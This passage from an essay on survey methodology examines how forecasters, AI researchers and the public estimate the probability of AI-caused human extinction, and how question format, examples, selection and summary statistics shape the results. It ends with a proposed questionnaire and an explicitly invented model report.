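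Another commenter agreed, but replied that "less" could still be a lot, because the public's answers fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. He imagined a factor of 1,000 for superforecasters and 10,000 for experts. On AI, that would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1 in 263,000 and the experts' 3% into about 1 in 333,000, making the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Those factors are invented, but they show that the disagreement between the two groups could depend on the format even if it affected both groups much less than the public.

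Nobody had tested this when the comments appeared, and no published test seems to have followed.

Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers "at some scale". They doubt that it would be drastic, because researchers who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher numbers. The evidence for this is shaky. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% for those who had thought a lot about the risks and 5% for those who had thought little. But on the broader question about an extremely bad outcome, two tables in the paper conflict. One reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave a probability above 10%, while the other reports a median of 5% for the same group. If 71% of the group answered above 10%, the median must be above 10% too. Even if people who had thought more did give higher percentages, that wouldn't show how they would answer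 on a different scale.

The case for practice also depends on what forecasters have practised. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish judgements that are coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability, from judgements that match what happens. Superforecasters earned the name by predicting events accurately, and quick feedback probably helped. Weather forecasters also get quick feedback, since they find out the next day how they did. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, it rains on about 70% of the occasions when US weather forecasters say 70%, whereas the foreign policy experts Philip Tetlock studied were generally overconfident.

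Nobody gets that kind of feedback on one-in-a-million forecasts, and the quadratic scoring rule barely penalises errors in such small probabilities. A forecaster who said 0.0001% whenever the true chance was 0.1% could still earn an excellent score over her career.

The tests of top forecasters that the institute planned in September 2023 would help fill this gap. A simple check for contradictions could use two unrelated events. A forecaster who gives each a 0.1% chance should give both happening a 0.0001% chance. Stan Pinsent suggested recalculating the XPT results without the people who did badly on such questions, or with less weight on their answers. That would show whether the 0.38% comes from people who can tell small probabilities apart.

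The institute doesn't appear to have published the results. After the first XPT questions resolved in 2025, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

### What the Mathematical Olympiad does and doesn't show

Forecasters' records on other questions offer an indirect check on their extinction estimates. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that XPT participants assigned in 2022 to this result and to the scores AI systems later reached on three standard tests.

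| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Olympiad result favours the experts, who thought it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did (8.6% against 2.3%). It doesn't prove the superforecasters' figure wrong, because events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now give the experts' view a weight of about 79%. The other three rows also favour the experts, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because a general speed-up in AI would raise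 all four scores together.

Over all 38 resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. One explanation for both the AI and the green technology results is that the experts expected faster technological change of every kind, which happened to be right for AI.

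Extinction also depends on much more than how fast AI progresses. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 38% chance that sufficiently powerful AI will exist by 2100, and a 1% chance that it will cause extinction if it does. (These two probabilities are invented.) Even if the Olympiad result convinced her that such AI was certain to arrive, her estimate would rise only to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. To go higher, she would have to change her mind about what powerful AI would do, and the Olympiad result provides little evidence about that. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any very low estimate that depends mainly on AI progress being slow.

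A low estimate can also look accurate when it isn't. Suppose 20 unrelated disasters each have a 3% chance of happening this decade. The chance that none happens is 0.97^20, or about 54%. So more than half the time, a forecaster who said 0% for all 20 would finish the decade with a perfect score, ahead of one who gave the correct 3%. Similarly, individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur.

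Other signs of skill don't settle which extinction estimates to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Participants who were better at predicting the others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, but predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting events. A commenter under the 2023 announcement notes that a few forecasters and forecasting groups with especially strong records give higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster. He admits that the sample is small and that he may have noticed these cases because he agrees with them.

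### Who chose to answer

Some expert estimates may be high because of who chose to respond. The AI Impacts survey reached 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 15%. Of the people who answered the broader question, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They made up fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited. If worried researchers were much more likely to take part, the typical AI researcher could think the risk is far below 5%.

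The bias may not have been so large. The invitations described the subject only vaguely and offered $50, which should have attracted people with no strong views about extinction. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. The respondents also do not look like alarmists. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

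A different worry about the XPT experts is that many had ties to effective altruism and half dropped out. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whom the organisers found through lists of publications, gave a median of 5%, higher than the XPT experts' 3%. Their question had no end date and included disempowerment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it seems that a group of AI specialists can give a median of a few per cent without being recruited from effective altruism.

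More strongly self-selected groups give much higher estimates. Among 59 people at a summit for those who work on threats to humanity's existence, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 25%. People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it, so this figure doesn't represent the opinion of AI experts in general. That doesn't make it wrong, since the attendees may have chosen the work because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing.

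Selection may also lower the superforecasters' figures. Forecasting tournaments need questions that resolve within a year or two, and little usually changes in that time. People inclined to expect little change will therefore do well and are more likely to become superforecasters. The same inclination would lead them to underestimate the probability of an unprecedented event decades away, if that event is in fact likely.

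The method used in the AI Impacts survey could help measure selection among researchers. Before the main survey, its organisers offered the $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another, and the paid group was much more likely to respond. In a future edition, they could compare the two groups' estimates. If the extra people who answered for the money gave much lower probabilities of extinction, the researchers who never answered would probably give lower ones too.

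## Writing a better question and reporting its result

A survey can't stop people from rounding, guessing or answering out of fear, but it can show how much these affect the results if it asks a few questions instead of one.

A survey may not need to ask for a probability. A newspaper that wants to know whether people are more worried than last year can repeat last year's verbal question word for word. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* (Mol, Botzen and colleagues, 2020) cites research on flu vaccination suggesting that a verbal question can predict behaviour better than a percentage. A charity choosing which threat to campaign on could ask for a ranking. People do need a probability if they want to compare the public's estimates with forecasters' or weigh the cost of prevention against lives saved.

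### Defining extinction

The XPT's organisers spent about six months writing definitions, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They had found that the bad outcomes described in earlier writing about AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. Their own definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

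People won't read a three-page definition in an online survey, so the survey writer has to specify in two or three sentences how few survivors count as extinction, what the end date is, and whether AI has "caused" extinction if terrorists use it to design a virus. The writer can then add a check question asking whether it would be extinction if 10 million people survived. Anyone who says yes has a different event in mind, and the analyst can look at their probability estimates separately.

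Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, suggests also asking about disasters that fall just short of extinction. An extra question about a disaster that leaves 1% of people alive (about 80 million) would let respondents who are imagining that outcome report it.

### The questionnaire

| Step | What respondents do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the chance that tomorrow will be cloudy, and the chance that it will be cloudy with rain | Practice, and a quick test of how they use probabilities |
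| 2 | Read the definition and answer the check question | Finds people who have another event in mind |
| 3 | Give the chance of extinction from AI and from an asteroid, in random order, as a percentage or a 1-in-X chance, with or without examples of rare events | Shows how much the answer depends on the format and the examples, and how low each person's answers go |
| 4 | Say what their answer about AI meant | Separates estimates from "no idea" |
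| 5 | See that answer in the other format, and keep or change it | Catches slips with decimals and denominators |
| 6 | Say whether AI or an asteroid is likelier to cause extinction | Gives a result that doesn't depend on numbers |
| 7 | Answer step 3 again a month later (a random third of the sample) | Tests whether the answers are stable |

Bruine de Bruin and Carman used weather questions as a warm-up because people know weather probabilities from forecasts. Mol and colleagues noticed that asking for the probability of cloud and the probability of cloud with rain can also reveal confusion, since the second can't be higher than the first. About 7% of their respondents gave a higher probability for cloud with rain.

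Step 3 includes the four-group experiment on format and examples, so a computer should assign each person to a group at random. The questions about AI and the asteroid need separate screens. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that medical specialists who marked several probabilities on one line seemed to space their marks to look neat.

The percentage box must accept decimals. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a slider limited to whole numbers may make low answers harder to give. The 1-in-X box needs a "cannot happen" option, because no value of X gives a probability of zero. Both formats need a "don't know" box.

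Step 5, which checks an answer with the respondent, is meant for cases like Lina Khan's. By Karger's account, Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI. Asked whether that meant no chance at all, she said it wasn't zero, maybe 15%. She might have changed her answer if she had seen a screen with the message "15% is about 1 in 7. Is that what you meant?" Stan Pinsent suggests a similar check on pairs of answers. Someone who says 2% for AI and 1% for an asteroid would read that her answers make AI only twice as likely as an asteroid to cause extinction, and could then revise either number. The analyst should keep the original answers as well, because respondents can take a check like this as a hint that their first number was wrong.

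### Comparisons and steps

In a comparative question, respondents say whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than an event with a known probability, instead of producing a number themselves. The computer then uses their answer to pick the next comparison. Seven known events, in order of probability, create eight intervals. Each answer halves the number of possible intervals, so three questions are enough to place someone in one of them.

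Runs of coin tosses can fill the gaps between the probabilities of familiar events. The chance of 10 heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of 20 in a row is about 1 in a million. But if the survey doesn't print these probabilities, a respondent's mistakes about a familiar event will distort the result. Suppose she thinks 1 person in 10,000 dies from lightning and the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 20,000. She will truthfully say that AI is less likely than lightning, and the analyst, who knows the lightning figure is 1 in 300,000, will put her estimate for AI at least 15 times too low. Printing the probabilities prevents this error but brings back the risk of anchoring.

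In Pinsent's stepwise question, respondents choose the order of magnitude first. They don't need to know anything about lightning, though he admits that the task is more abstract. The labels on the ranges should be ordinary numbers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites research in which even experts misread logarithmic scales and people had particular trouble with negative powers of ten.

There isn't much evidence that either method makes answers more accurate. In the interview, Karger described an unfinished experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about unlikely events gave more accurate answers than others. He didn't say which, and he wasn't sure the result would hold because the experiment had only a few hundred participants so far.

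People can misjudge a small probability even when the response scale has room for it. Mol and colleagues asked 1,848 homeowners on Dutch floodplains how often a flood would reach their house, and gave them a logarithmic scale with a separate box for "never". The dikes around most of these homes were supposed to withstand anything short of a 1-in-1,250-year flood. Yet 28% of the homeowners ticked "never", about 10% expected a flood at least every ten years, and most overestimated the probability. Few answers fell between "never" and once in 100 years. Nobody answered in percentages, so we can't tell whether the homeowners would have done worse that way.

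The "never" box also complicates counting zeros, because only about 15% of the same people had chosen zero when the options were verbal.

Comparisons are also hard to check for consistency. Ibeling and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows rapidly as a survey adds events. Four possible outcomes can form 14 groupings ("AI or a pandemic", for example), which make 91 pairs, and ten outcomes make more than half a million. A survey can include only a few consistency checks, such as whether someone who ranks AI above lightning and lightning above an asteroid also ranks AI above an asteroid.

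The lowest probability on a list of comparisons can determine the median answer. Karger says that when the institute removed the rarest events from its list of examples, several people gave the lowest probability still on it. They may have had no idea how small the chance was, or they may have meant "as low as possible". Suppose 60% of a sample always choose the lowest probability listed. If the list ends at 1 in 10,000, that will be the median. If it ends at 1 in 10 million, the median will be 1,000 times lower, though nobody's belief has changed. So the last option should be "less likely than any of these", and the analyst should report it in those words instead of converting it to a number.

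A question can also break extinction into stages. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend diagrams of conditional steps to keep forecasters away from tiny probabilities for as long as possible. A respondent might give a 40% chance that AI far more capable than people will exist by 2100, a 10% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 5% chance that this leads to extinction, which multiply to 0.2%. But the number of steps can also affect the result. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% every time gets about 3% after five steps and 0.1% after ten.

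### Choosing a summary

Suppose nine people give these answers:

0%, 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 50%

The mean and the median are calculated in the usual way. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst averages the log-odds of the answers and converts the result back into a probability. The last summary is the share of people whose answers are at or above a threshold, here 1%.

| Summary | Result | Possible headline |
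|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | Public sees 9% chance that AI will wipe us out |
| Median | 1% | Typical person puts AI extinction risk at 1 in 100 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | Public rates AI extinction a 1-in-640 chance |
| Share at 1% or more | 56% | Most people give AI at least a 1% chance of ending humanity |

The mean and the median can include the zero as it is, and it counts as below the threshold. But the geometric mean needs a substitute for it, because zero has no log-odds. The table uses 1 in 10 million. Using 1 in a billion would give a geometric mean of about 1 in 1,070, and leaving the zero out would give 1 in 190. Because one person's zero can change the result more than fivefold, an analyst who reports the geometric mean should show it with at least two substitutes.

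The mean depends just as heavily on the person who said 50%, whose answer accounts for 60% of it. If the analyst leaves him out because he had no idea, the mean falls to 4.1%.

For a general audience, the median and the share above a threshold are the best pair to report, because neither changes much when one person gives an extreme answer. The analyst should fix the threshold before seeing the data. In this sample, 56% answered "1% or more" and 44% answered "more than 1%", so an analyst who picked the threshold afterwards could choose whether to report a majority. The geometric mean is most useful for comparing question formats, because their effects tend to be multiplicative. The mean is the right summary for calculating expected deaths only if the high answers are real estimates.

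### How many people to ask

A tenfold difference between two formats is a difference of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / 1²

respondents, where s is the standard deviation of the answers on that scale. For extinction from AI, the middle 90% of the XPT forecasters' nonzero answers ran from one in a million to 37%. If the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, s is about 1.7. Lay answers are probably more scattered, so it is safer to assume 3, which would put about two-thirds of answers within a factor of 1,000 of the centre on either side.

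Each group needs about 141 people if s is 3, 63 if s is 2, and 251 if s is 4. These sizes are for comparing geometric means. Comparing medians takes over 50% more people. The analyst would again need to replace zeros with another value, unless the test uses only the order of the answers.

Testing whether the format and the examples strengthen each other's effect takes more people, because it involves comparing two differences. Detecting a tenfold interaction requires about 282 people in each of the four groups. Some people will say "don't know", so 400 per group, or 1,600 in all, is a sensible target. An effect as large as the institute's 600,000-fold drop would be detectable with fewer than ten people per group.

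### A model report

The results below are invented.

> We asked 1,600 US adults: "By human extinction, we mean that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive anywhere. What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction before the end of 2100? Include cases where people use AI to cause it on purpose." We randomly assigned them to four groups of 400. Two groups typed a percentage and two completed "1 in ___". One group in each format first saw ten events with known probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Everyone could answer "don't know".

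| Format | Don't know | Exactly 50% (or 1 in 2) | Zero or "cannot happen" | 1% or more | Median | AI likelier than an asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 9% | 12% | 13% | 62% | 3% | 61% |
| Percentage, with examples | 10% | 8% | 15% | 41% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 1-in-X | 11% | 9% | 17% | 36% | 1 in 500 | 62% |
| 1-in-X, with examples | 12% | 4% | 21% | 27% | 1 in 3,000 | 60% |

> Shares are percentages of everyone in the group, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Medians exclude "don't know" answers but include zeros, and sampling error alone could make them wrong by a factor of two or three. Of those who answered exactly 50%, 58% said afterwards that they had no idea what the chances were.

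In these results, the examples lower the median sixfold and the 1-in-X format lowers it fifteenfold. Together they lower it ninetyfold, so neither changes the other's effect. A journalist with room for one sentence could write, "About six in ten Americans think AI is more likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, but their typical estimate of the chance by 2100 ranged from 3% to 1 in 3,000, depending on how the pollster asked."
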